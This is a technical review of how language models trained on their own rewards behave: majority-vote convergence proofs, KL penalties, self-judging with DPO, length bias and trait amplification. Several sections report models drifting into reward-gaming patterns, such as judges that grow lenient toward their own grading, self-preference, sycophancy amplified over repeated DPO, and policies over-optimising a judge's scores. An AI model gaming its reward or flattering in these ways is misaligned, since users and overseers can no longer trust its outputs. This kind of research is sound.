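| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority answer | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
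| Correct answer | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| All other answers | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.93 while accuracy falls from 30% to about 3%. If the answer that started at 0.40 had been correct, the same updates would have raised accuracy to 93%.

The theorem rests on two assumptions:

1. The majority answer is the same in every round.
2. Every update raises the probability of that answer.

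Under these assumptions, He and colleagues conclude that $p_k$ converges to 1 and that the remaining probability eventually shrinks by the factor $e^{-1/\beta}$ per round. The limiting policy is

$$\pi_\infty(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'\text{ with the first majority answer}}\pi_0(y'\mid x)}$$

for responses that give the first majority answer, and zero for all others. This is the starting model restricted to one answer. Different ways of reasoning to that answer keep their relative probabilities, so the policy can be certain of its answer and still vary its wording. That holds for the exact update, which multiplies all majority responses by the same factor. An ordinary gradient step raises the scores of common responses faster than those of rare ones, so it need not preserve these proportions.

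The second assumption is too weak as stated, since a probability that rises in every round could still level off at 0.7. The full proof assumes instead that each update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance to that round's optimum. The remaining probability then eventually shrinks by at least the factor

$$1-\eta\,(1-e^{-1/\beta})$$

per round. This equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ only when every update reaches the exact optimum. With $\beta=1$, an exact update eventually removes about 63% of the remaining probability per round, whereas an update that covers a tenth of the distance removes about 6%.

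He et al. checked the theorem by training on one problem at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step to make the vote reliable. On four problems, the most common answer's share of rollouts rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps, and the most common answer never changed. They also trained on 25 problems, again one at a time, with a log-probability reward. The greedy-decoded answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them.

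The theorem describes one prompt in isolation. In another experiment, they sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, computed the majority rewards once, and made 1,024 updates without recomputing them. The majority reward reached its maximum of 1, as the formula predicts, but accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell to zero. The formula cannot predict this failure because it does not include how training on one prompt affects the others through shared parameters.

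### When the majority answer changes

The first assumption can fail by chance, because a less probable answer may win the vote in a small group of rollouts. Suppose an answer with probability 0.45 wins the first vote against one with probability 0.55. An exact update with $\beta=1$ then lowers the losing answer's probability from 0.55 to 0.31, and it will usually lose later votes too.

*PowerFlow* (2026) removes this randomness by using the expected majority reward, which is each answer's chance of winning the vote. The most likely answer has the best chance of winning, so its lead over every other answer grows in each round. If the starting policy gives every answer some probability and has a single most likely answer, the policy converges to that answer. The proof covers average behaviour, not a run with sampled votes.

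For sampled votes, *SIMIT* (2026) bounds the chance that the majority answer changes, using the initial gap between the most probable answer and the second most probable. As long as the initially most probable answer keeps winning the votes, exact updates never reduce this gap below its starting value. The majority is therefore most likely to change early on, when the gap is small.

Training on other prompts can also change the majority answer to a prompt. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* tested 66 difficult competition problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong. After 20 steps of majority-reward training, the majority was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many changes as sampling noise alone would produce. So a majority that starts wrong can become correct during a full run, although it was still wrong on the other 53 problems.

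### Slower progress under single gradient steps

A real training step usually makes a small move along the policy gradient, and it does not solve the KL-regularised problem exactly. This move can be calculated by hand for a problem with two possible answers, A and B, and three rollouts. Let $p$ be the probability of A and let $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be its logit, the score that the update changes.

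A rollout that answers A earns the majority reward unless both of the others answer B, so its chance of a reward is $1-(1-p)^2$. A rollout that answers B earns it with probability $1-p^2$. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ for answer A and $-p$ for answer B. Averaging the reward times this derivative gives the expected change in $z$ per unit of learning rate:

$$F=p(1-p)\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]-(1-p)\,p\left[1-p^2\right]=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

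*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) derives this drift for the simplest policy gradient, without a baseline. With three rollouts, subtracting the group's mean reward multiplies the drift by 2/3, and using GRPO instead multiplies it by $\sqrt2$, so the choice among these methods changes the speed of training but not its direction.

The drift is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so the policy moves towards whichever answer is already more likely. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) prove the same in *Co-RL* for GRPO with any odd group size of at least three. The probability of the correct answer goes to 1 if it starts above one half and to 0 if it starts below.

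*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* proves that, under the agreement reward with a sufficiently weak pull towards the uniform policy, the answer with the largest initial probability ends up with most of the probability. This holds from almost every starting point, for both natural-gradient and ordinary gradient updates. With more than two answers, that answer can start with less than half the probability.

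The formula for $F$ gives the change in the logit, and the probability itself changes more slowly near certainty. With learning rate $\eta$,

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2(2p-1)$$

Let $q=1-p$ be the probability of the other answer. When $q$ is small, it decreases at a rate of about $\eta q^2$, so it falls roughly as $1/(\eta t)$. Going from 99% to 99.9% certainty therefore takes about nine times as long as going from 90% to 99%, whereas the two would take equally long if $q$ decayed geometrically. The gradient fades because almost every group is unanimous near certainty, and a unanimous group produces no update with a mean baseline or GRPO.

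The four single-problem runs by He and colleagues slowed less than this. Between steps 20 and 50, the remaining probability fell by roughly 8% to 12% per step on average, which is closer to geometric decay. Their groups of 1,024 rollouts probably helped, since groups that large are rarely unanimous until the remaining probability is near 0.1%. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale small gradients, could also speed up the last stage of convergence. The hand-derived formula assumes plain gradient steps on a single score, so it predicts the direction of training better than the speed of a particular run.

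### A KL penalty measured from the starting model

In He and colleagues' theorem, the reference for the KL penalty is updated to the latest policy after every round. The penalty therefore restricts how far the policy can move in each round, but not how far it can move in total. Many training set-ups instead keep the starting model as the reference, which gives a different limit.

*SIMIT* analyses this case for exact updates. As long as the majority answer stays the same, every round has the same reward and reference, so the first update reaches the solution and later updates do not change it. In the example with a wrong majority at 0.40 and $\beta=1$, the majority stops at 0.64 and the correct answer stays at 0.18. The penalty keeps the correct answer among the samples but does not correct the error.

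The protection depends heavily on $\beta$. To keep the probability of the wrong majority answer at 0.90 in this example, $\beta$ must be about 0.38. At 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, all other answers have a combined probability of about $2 \times 10^{-11}$ in the exact solution. At 0.001, the penalty imposes almost no limit. A real run may end long before it reaches such a solution, but for reasons other than the penalty.

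GRPO can weaken the penalty further, because it divides only the reward part of the update by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* notes that this makes the effective strength of the penalty proportional to that standard deviation, which falls as the policy concentrates. In the example with $\beta=1$ and very large groups, the stopping point at 0.64 disappears, and the probability of the wrong majority answer keeps rising towards 1.

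### Guarantees for repeated self-rewarding

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic account, in which repeated rounds of self-rewarding overcome a poor starting model. The reward is the log-probability of a response under the latest policy. In each round, the model generates $n$ pairs of responses and learns from the difference in reward within each pair, with a KL penalty relative to the latest policy.

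The central quantity is the policy condition number, which applies Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient to the policy at round $t$:

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_t^*(x)$ is that policy's most probable response. A model that always gives its top response a probability of 0.5 has a condition number of 2, and one that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 responses has a condition number of 1,000.

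Their first result concerns a single update. It counts a prompt as a failure if the new policy gives its own top response a probability of at most one half. For the hardest problems, the failure rate after one update is at least of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose from. If the starting model is so diffuse that $\kappa_0\log|\Pi|$ is comparable to $n$, no method based on these samples can make failure rare in one step.

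The second result covers $T$ rounds. With $\beta$ at most of the order $1/\sqrt n$, and apart from logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its top response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most of the order

$$\frac{u+v_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt n},\qquad\text{where}\quad u=\frac{1}{\sqrt c}\quad\text{and}\quad v_T=\sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\left(1+\sqrt{nc}\right)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

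The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any policy in the run assigns to its own top response on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and its nearest competitor. The bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the number of samples halves it. The term $v_T$, which contains $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. For example, with $c=0.01$ and $n=10{,}000$, each round divides that term by about 3.3.

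Fu and colleagues interpret the fading term as the influence of a poor starting model wearing off, but the definition of $c$ limits how far the bound can fall. Because $c$ covers round 0 as well as the later rounds, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The fading term therefore starts no larger than the permanent term $1/\sqrt c$, and further rounds can at most halve the bound. If the starting model is very uncertain on even one prompt, $c$ is small and the permanent term stays large.

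The guarantee also concerns confidence, not correctness, because neither the definition of failure nor the bound refers to the correct answer. If the correct response is the starting model's second most probable, exact updates soon give almost all the probability to the most probable one. Accuracy then falls to nearly zero, although this is complete success under Fu and colleagues' definition. Repeated rounds can remove the starting model's uncertainty, but exact updates preserve its ranking of the responses.

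Fu and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for the success of self-rewarding language models, including those of Yuan and colleagues. But the theorem does not cover the grades that Yuan and colleagues' model gave its own responses when prompted to act as a judge, because such grades can disagree with the model's log-probabilities.

### The solver-verifier gap

A model may be able to pick out better responses than it usually writes. Song and colleagues (2024) named this difference the generation-verification gap. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a closely related quantity determines when self-improvement stops.

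Sun and colleagues measure the solver's and verifier's uncertainty as average negative log-probabilities. The solver's uncertainty $U_s$ comes from one ordinary response per prompt. For the verifier's uncertainty $U_v$, the model generates several responses, scores them, discards those with low scores and keeps the most probable of the rest after adjusting for length. The gap between the two uncertainties is $G=U_s-U_v$. The model then trains on the responses it kept.

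They assume that both uncertainties fall at rates set by a driving term $E$, which grows with the gap:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-a_sE,\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-a_vE,\qquad E\approx kG-b$$

The positive constant $k$ sets how strongly the gap drives training, and the constant $b$ allows training to stop before the gap reaches zero. The solver improves faster than the verifier, so $a_s>a_v$ and the gap narrows. The solution is exponential:

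$$G(t)\approx\left(G_0-\frac bk\right)e^{-k(a_s-a_v)t}+\frac bk$$

The solver's uncertainty approaches the limit

$$U_{s,\infty}=U_{s,0}-\frac{a_s}{a_s-a_v}\left(G_0-\frac bk\right)$$

Suppose the solver starts at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.6, where lower is better. If the solver improves twice as fast as the verifier and training stops when the gap between them is 0.1, the solver ends at 0.4 and the verifier at 0.3. If the verifier had started at 0.5, the solver would have ended at 0.2. A given solver therefore improves more when the initial gap is larger.

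Sun and colleagues trained small models from the Phi and Llama families for 10 passes through the training prompts and fitted exponential curves to the uncertainties. For Phi-4-mini, the curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in four settings ($R^2 > 0.9$). Accuracy on the training problems rose from 30% to 45% on MATH and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K. In a separate comparison of three versions of a one-billion-parameter model, the version that had already been through reinforcement learning improved most slowly, as the theoretical model predicts when little of the gap remains.

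The good fit provides limited support for the mechanism, because many processes that slow down produce curves close to an exponential, and ten epochs provide few points for telling them apart. Sun and colleagues call their approach phenomenological because they chose equations to describe the observed behaviour and did not derive them from how a network learns. The equations predict a limit for uncertainty, not for accuracy. Accuracy rose as uncertainty fell in these experiments, but the equations do not require this.

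Sharpening may be one reason the gap closes. If a policy produces the same response every time, choosing the best of several samples gives the same result as taking one, so selection can no longer improve the response, even if it is wrong.

### When convergence improves accuracy

If training takes every prompt to the starting model's preferred answer, its effect on accuracy follows directly. Let $p_x$ be the starting model's probability of answering problem $x$ correctly. Accuracy before and after training is

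$$A_0=\mathbb{E}_x[p_x],\qquad A_\infty=\Pr_x[\text{the preferred answer to }x\text{ is correct}]$$

Final accuracy is high only if the preferred answer is usually right. Accuracy improves only if the preferred answer is right more often than a single random sample. If the model initially answers problem $x$ correctly with probability $p_x$, its accuracy on that problem rises by $1-p_x$ when the preferred answer is correct and falls by $p_x$ when that answer is wrong.

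Yang and colleagues give an example in which training lowers accuracy. A model answers half of its problems correctly with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.2, for an average accuracy of 0.55. Training raises the first probability to 1 and lowers the second to 0, so average accuracy falls to 0.50. Sharpening raises accuracy by only 0.1 on the first half, where the model was already reliable, but lowers it by 0.2 on the second half, where the model had sometimes answered correctly.

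The result is very different for a model that is moderately reliable on most problems. Suppose its probability of answering correctly is 0.6 on 80% of the problems and 0.1 on the rest. Its average accuracy starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.80, provided that its preferred answers in the second group are wrong. For a problem in that group, ten samples from the starting model would include a correct answer about 65% of the time, but after complete convergence the model would never produce one.

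## What happens when the model judges its own answers?

A judge reward may have no fixed objective, so the convergence results for majority, agreement and log-probability rewards do not cover it. Most of the evidence about its stability comes instead from experiments lasting a few rounds. Some models in those experiments improved in every round, while others peaked after one or two rounds and then got worse.

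### Three rounds on Llama 2 70B

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. An earlier fine-tuned model had written the grading examples, each with a short justification and a score. They kept only the examples whose scores ranked the responses in the same order as human annotators had.

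Each later round had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model graded every response.
4. The highest-graded and lowest-graded responses to a prompt formed a preference pair, unless their grades were equal.

The judging prompt offered five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Before any training on grading examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs using this prompt, but on only 26.6% using a prompt that presented the five grades as a choice between quality levels.

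Yuan and colleagues trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the KL-penalised objective, whose best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on }x$$

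A standard model of preferences, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the probability that response $y_w$ beats response $y_l$ to $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The term that depends only on the prompt cancels in the difference, so DPO can minimise

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

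If the reference is the model at the start of the round, the margin $m$ starts at zero and the loss at 0.693. With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the rejected one raises $m$ to 0.139 and lowers the loss to 0.626.

The preference labels stay the same while the model trains on a round's pairs. The reward changes only when the updated model grades the next batch of responses, so it changes in a few large steps, whereas a majority-vote reward in GRPO can change at every update.

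| | Round 1 (human data only) | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares two models' responses to 805 prompts. The results date from 2024 and the model is now far out of date, so only the trend from round to round is still of interest.

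Both the responses and the judging improved, but most of the improvement in judging came from the human grading examples, which raised agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-rewarding added another 3 points. The responses also more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have helped the win rate. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell slightly from 60.3% to 57.7%. After the first round, the training also relied on an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, which compared checkpoints every 200 steps to decide when to stop.

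### Training the judge as well

After round 1, Yuan and colleagues' model trained on its responses but never on its gradings. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that a judge that does not improve will soon limit how much the responses can improve, and adds a step to train the judge. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, the model wrote seven responses and graded each one 11 times. The researchers then took the response whose grades varied most and prompted the same model, as a "meta-judge", to compare pairs of that response's gradings and pick the more accurate one. They used DPO to train the model to prefer both the winning gradings and the high-graded responses.

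The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after a statistical correction for response length. The starting model had already learned from human-ranked data how to grade answers.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on responses only | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Trained on gradings too | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Training the judge appears to help, though the advantage varies from 0.6 points in round 3 to 4 points in round 4. The model trained on its gradings only in the first two rounds. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points.

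There is little sign that judge training made the judge more accurate. After four rounds, the trained judge agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of 170 response pairs, compared with 53.0% without judge training. With so few pairs, each figure has a standard error of nearly 4 points. In another test, where each judge picked its own best and worst responses and GPT-4 checked the choice, the two scored 64.5% and 64.4%.

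The judge became more lenient. Its mean grade for responses from the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which did not change with training, rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. The meta-judge probably caused this. When two gradings gave different scores, it chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Ordinary self-rewarding omits the gradient term that would directly train a model to give higher grades, but training on the meta-judge's choices reintroduced a similar pressure.

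### Judging mathematics one step at a time

Whole-response grades work less well for mathematics, where one wrong line can spoil a long solution. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge. Its agreement with humans was 0.88 when it compared individual reasoning steps, but 0.32 when it scored complete solutions.

Their method therefore has the model write six candidates for each step of a solution and compare them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins becomes part of the solution, and DPO trains the model to prefer it to the candidate with the fewest. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math and compared it with grading complete solutions. The figures are average accuracies over six sets of problems, and round 1 again means fine-tuning on outside data.

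| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, judging steps | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 7B, grading solutions | 51.9% | 50.2% | 51.1% | 53.1% |
| 72B, judging steps | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |
| 72B, grading solutions | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |

Judging steps gave larger and steadier gains. But much of the difference comes from two small competition sets of 30 and 40 problems. These sets account for about 60% of the 7B model's average gain from judging steps and about 80% of the 72B model's, and a few lucky answers can change the scores on them considerably. The 7B model's rise from 69.5% to 73.3% on the much larger MATH set is stronger evidence.

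The judge did not improve. On 500 held-out comparisons, the 7B model's accuracy was 92.8% in round 1 and 92.2% in round 4, and the 72B model's was 95.6% in both rounds. The solutions still got better over three rounds, which counts against the idea that progress must stop as soon as the judge stops improving. The judge was strong from the start because it had outside supervision. OpenAI's o1 model wrote its training examples, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those that agreed with a reward model trained on a public dataset of step-by-step labels.

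### Improvement that stops or reverses

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of training with a prompted judge as a baseline for their method, DICE. Their models had already been trained with DPO on a preference dataset but had no special training as judges. DICE takes its reward from the DPO formula, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, instead of a grading prompt, so a response scores well if the latest round of training made it more probable. The win rates below are corrected for length.

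| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, judge reward | 18.20% | 20.30% | 21.80% | 16.86% |
| Llama-3-8B, DICE | 18.20% | 25.08% | 27.55% | 20.61% |
| Zephyr-7B, judge reward | 12.69% | 15.36% | 14.14% | 13.95% |
| Zephyr-7B, DICE | 12.69% | 19.03% | 20.71% | 14.02% |

With the judge reward, Llama-3-8B ended below its starting point. DICE reached higher scores but lost about 7 points in round 3 on both models. Two quite different rewards failed at the same stage, so the cause may be something the runs shared. Chen and colleagues suspect the prompts, which were the same in every round, but did not test this.

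Coarse grading may also have limited the judge. On a five-point scale, good responses often tie, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that more responses approached the maximum score as training went on. Two responses graded 4.9 and 4.8 still form a preference pair, which DPO treats the same as a pair graded 5 and 1.

### Length bias

A judge that favours long responses makes the next model write longer ones. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* limits this when choosing the pairs. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest grades for a prompt. Any response with a grade of at least

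$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max}+\rho\,S_{\min}$$

counts as a top response, and the shortest of these becomes the preferred one. The rejected response is the longest in a matching band at the bottom. With grades between 3 and 5 and $\rho=0.1$, for instance, a short response graded 4.8 would replace a long one graded 5.

In the fourth round of training on responses only, setting $\rho$ to 0.3 instead of 0 reduced the average response length from 2,063 to 1,806 characters. The uncorrected win rate fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, while the length-corrected rate rose from 34.7% to 35.8%. GPT-4, which judged the benchmark, evidently gave longer responses higher scores too, so uncorrected win rates can hide length bias.

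DICE had a stronger length bias at first. In Zephyr-7B's first round, its preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted a small penalty per character, chosen to bring the average difference close to zero. This change alone raised the length-corrected win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%. Doubling the penalty cut the responses to less than half their length and lowered the win rate to 14.4%.

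Length bias does not explain every decline. Chen and colleagues found that performance also fell with the prompted judge, whose choices were already about as balanced in length as the same procedure could make them (the best penalty was zero).

### Preference for one's own outputs

Judges can also favour their own text, but this is less universal than researchers once assumed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on 100 prompts. Eight favoured their own responses, nine favoured others' responses, and three showed almost no bias. Scores ranged from −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, with zero meaning no bias. Reasoning before judging does not reliably remove the bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, gave their own responses higher win rates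 than reference judgements did.

These experiments compare a model's responses with those of other models. In self-rewarding training, the same model usually wrote every candidate, so a uniform bonus for its own work raises every grade equally and cancels out. The bias affects training only if the judge gives higher grades to the candidates most typical of the model. In that case, it would act somewhat like a log-probability reward and sharpen the policy towards responses that are already likely.

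### Preference pairs that become too alike

As a model improves, its worst responses improve too, and the two halves of a preference pair grow more similar. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) measured this in the model's internal representations and argues that it removes the training signal. The gradient of the DPO loss shows why:

$$\nabla\mathcal L=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]$$

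The bracketed term is the change that would make the preferred response more likely, minus the change that would make the rejected response more likely. If the responses are nearly identical, so are the two changes, and the gradient approaches zero. The proposed remedy takes the rejected response from the initial model when that model's lowest-graded response scores below the current model's lowest-graded response. It also uses a further-trained "future" model to guide the choice of preferred responses.

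A vanishing gradient would explain why a model stops improving, but not why Llama-3-8B lost 5 points in round 3. Performance can fall only if the remaining signal points in a harmful direction. Pairs of similar responses could cause this as well, because small grading errors are more likely to reverse the order of two responses that are almost equally good.

### Checking consistency between rounds

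*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) reduces the influence of such unreliable pairs by comparing the judgements of successive models. In each round, the current model and the previous round's model rank the same five responses. Kendall's $\tau$ measures their agreement as the share of pairs of responses that the two rankings order the same way, minus the share they order differently. The consistency rate $C$ is the average of $(\tau+1)/2$ over all prompts. If the rankings agree on eight of the ten pairs, $\tau$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.8.

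Training then uses each preference pair in both directions:

$$\mathcal L=-C\log\sigma(m)-(1-C)\log\sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)=C$. If the consistency rate $C$ is 0.8, the model should be 80% confident in the preference, whereas plain DPO would push it towards 100%. If $C$ is 0.5, the model should have no preference.

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3 on human data and then ran five rounds of self-rewarding. The table gives the average accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions.

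| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% | 79.32% | 75.55% | 68.59% |
| CREAM | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% | 83.65% | 83.08% | 82.73% |

CREAM avoided the collapse, though it did not keep improving indefinitely. After two rounds, it also did better than a penalty on divergence from the reference model (81.81%) and a hand-picked fixed consistency rate (81.29%).

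The rankings under plain self-rewarding were unstable. The starting model and the model after round 1 had a consistency rate of 0.39, below the average of 0.5 expected from unrelated rankings. They chose the same best and worst responses for only 3% of prompts, compared with 5% expected by chance. With CREAM, the consistency rate was 0.73 for the same comparison and 0.92 one round later.

Two successive models can agree at a high rate and still rank answers wrongly, because they can share a mistake. Their agreement also tends to rise simply because the updates between them become smaller. CREAM's preferences matched the correct ranking at most about 70% of the time. With the weaker Llama-2, two rounds of CREAM raised average accuracy only from 49.4% to 50.5%, while an external reward model with access to the correct answers raised it to 59.4%.

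Most of these results also do not come from a prompted judge. Like DICE, Wang and colleagues calculated rewards from log-probabilities relative to a reference model, because models of about 7 billion parameters graded poorly. When they used a grading prompt instead, performance began to fall in the first round of self-rewarding.

### Whether biases grow over repeated rounds

Response length and lenient grading both increased from round to round in the experiments above. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) cites several other reports of amplification. Ren et al. (2024) proved in a theoretical model that repeated training strengthens a model's initial biases, and observed this for length bias under DPO. Wang et al. (2025) found that political bias grew when GPT-2 trained on political documents it had written. Xu et al. (2024) found that models trained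 on their own outputs came to prefer their own writing more strongly.

Roe and colleagues' own results mostly suggest the opposite. They gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and then trained models on their predecessors' outputs over repeated cycles. They counted a trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points on a 100-point scale by the fourth cycle or later.

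When each cycle fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on outputs from the previous cycle's model, traits usually stayed level or faded. Only 12 of 270 runs with free-form documents showed amplification. Amplification also occurred in some fine-tuning on chat responses, but it was fragile. In one case, superstitious optimism grew strongly, but none of ten repetitions with new random seeds reproduced the increase.

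Roe and colleagues got a different result with DPO, treating the latest model's responses as preferred and the initial model's as rejected in each cycle. When training continued from the latest model, traits grew reliably across many settings, sometimes to an extreme. The responses often remained fairly coherent, though in some runs the sentences became very short. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, most of the growth disappeared.

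These differences in design therefore explain much of the apparent conflict. Imitating a fresh batch of outputs copies a trait, usually with some loss, while continual DPO pushes the same weights further from the initial model in every cycle. The self-rewarding methods in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* and in the work of Yuan and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues also apply DPO repeatedly to the latest model, so they resemble the setting in which traits grew.

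Self-rewarding differs from Roe and colleagues' setup, in which no model judged the responses. There, the preferred response always came from the newer model, which fixed the direction of training in advance. In self-rewarding, both responses normally come from the current model, and a trait grows only if the judge tends to favour it. A consistent bias towards longer responses would therefore build up, while a bias that changed direction between rounds would partly cancel out. The remedy in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* is closer to Roe and colleagues' setup because it takes some rejected responses from the initial model. This restores the contrast within each pair, but it could also strengthen any trait that distinguishes the current model from the initial one, good or bad.

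### Judge rewards in large released models

Some large released models have trained on their own judgements. DeepSeek's technical report for DeepSeek-V3 (2024) describes using the model's own votes, guided by written principles, as feedback on open-ended questions. Moonshot AI's report for Kimi K2 (2025), a model with about a trillion parameters, describes having the model compare pairs of its own responses against written criteria, some from human annotators. The results serve as rewards for tasks with no checkable answer.

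Kimi K2's judge first learns from preference data. During reinforcement learning, it keeps training on responses to problems with verifiable rewards, so that its standards follow externally checked results. Yuan and colleagues' judge learned from human rankings only at the start, and its grades could shift in later rounds without such correction.

Other training set-ups avoid the problem by keeping the judge separate. Li and colleagues, for example, used Qwen3.5-27B to grade the responses for every method in their writing and role-play experiments. This judge is frozen, but the policy can still over-optimise its scores.

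## What happens when the reward is agreement or confidence?

Agreement and confidence rewards need no grading prompt, so small models can use them, and training can recompute them at every update for hundreds of steps. In most experiments, accuracy first rises about as much as it would with an answer key. If training continues long enough on a large set of problems, accuracy usually falls, sometimes to zero.

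### Early gains with majority voting

Zuo and colleagues call their majority-vote method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because it trains on the test problems without their answers. They trained and tested each model on one benchmark at a time. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were correct before and after training.

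| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains were large in mathematics and small in science. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one accounts for more than three percentage points of accuracy. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its accuracy on the others.

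If training only sharpened the model's answers to each problem separately, accuracy would rise no higher than that of the starting model's majority vote, but these gains exceed that limit. He et al. sampled 1,024 answers per problem from each of the two Qwen2.5-Math models before training, and the majority answer was right 37.3% of the time for the smaller model and 50.8% for the larger one. After training, single answers were right 48.9% and 68.1% of the time. (He et al. label the problems AIME 2024, but the scores match Zuo et al.'s results for AMC.) Some majority answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right during training, presumably because of updates from other problems.

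Zuo and colleagues also found that most rewards can be correct even when the majority answer is usually wrong. When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those the answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers were scattered, and a wrong answer correctly earns 0 if it differs from the majority answer, even when the majority is also wrong.

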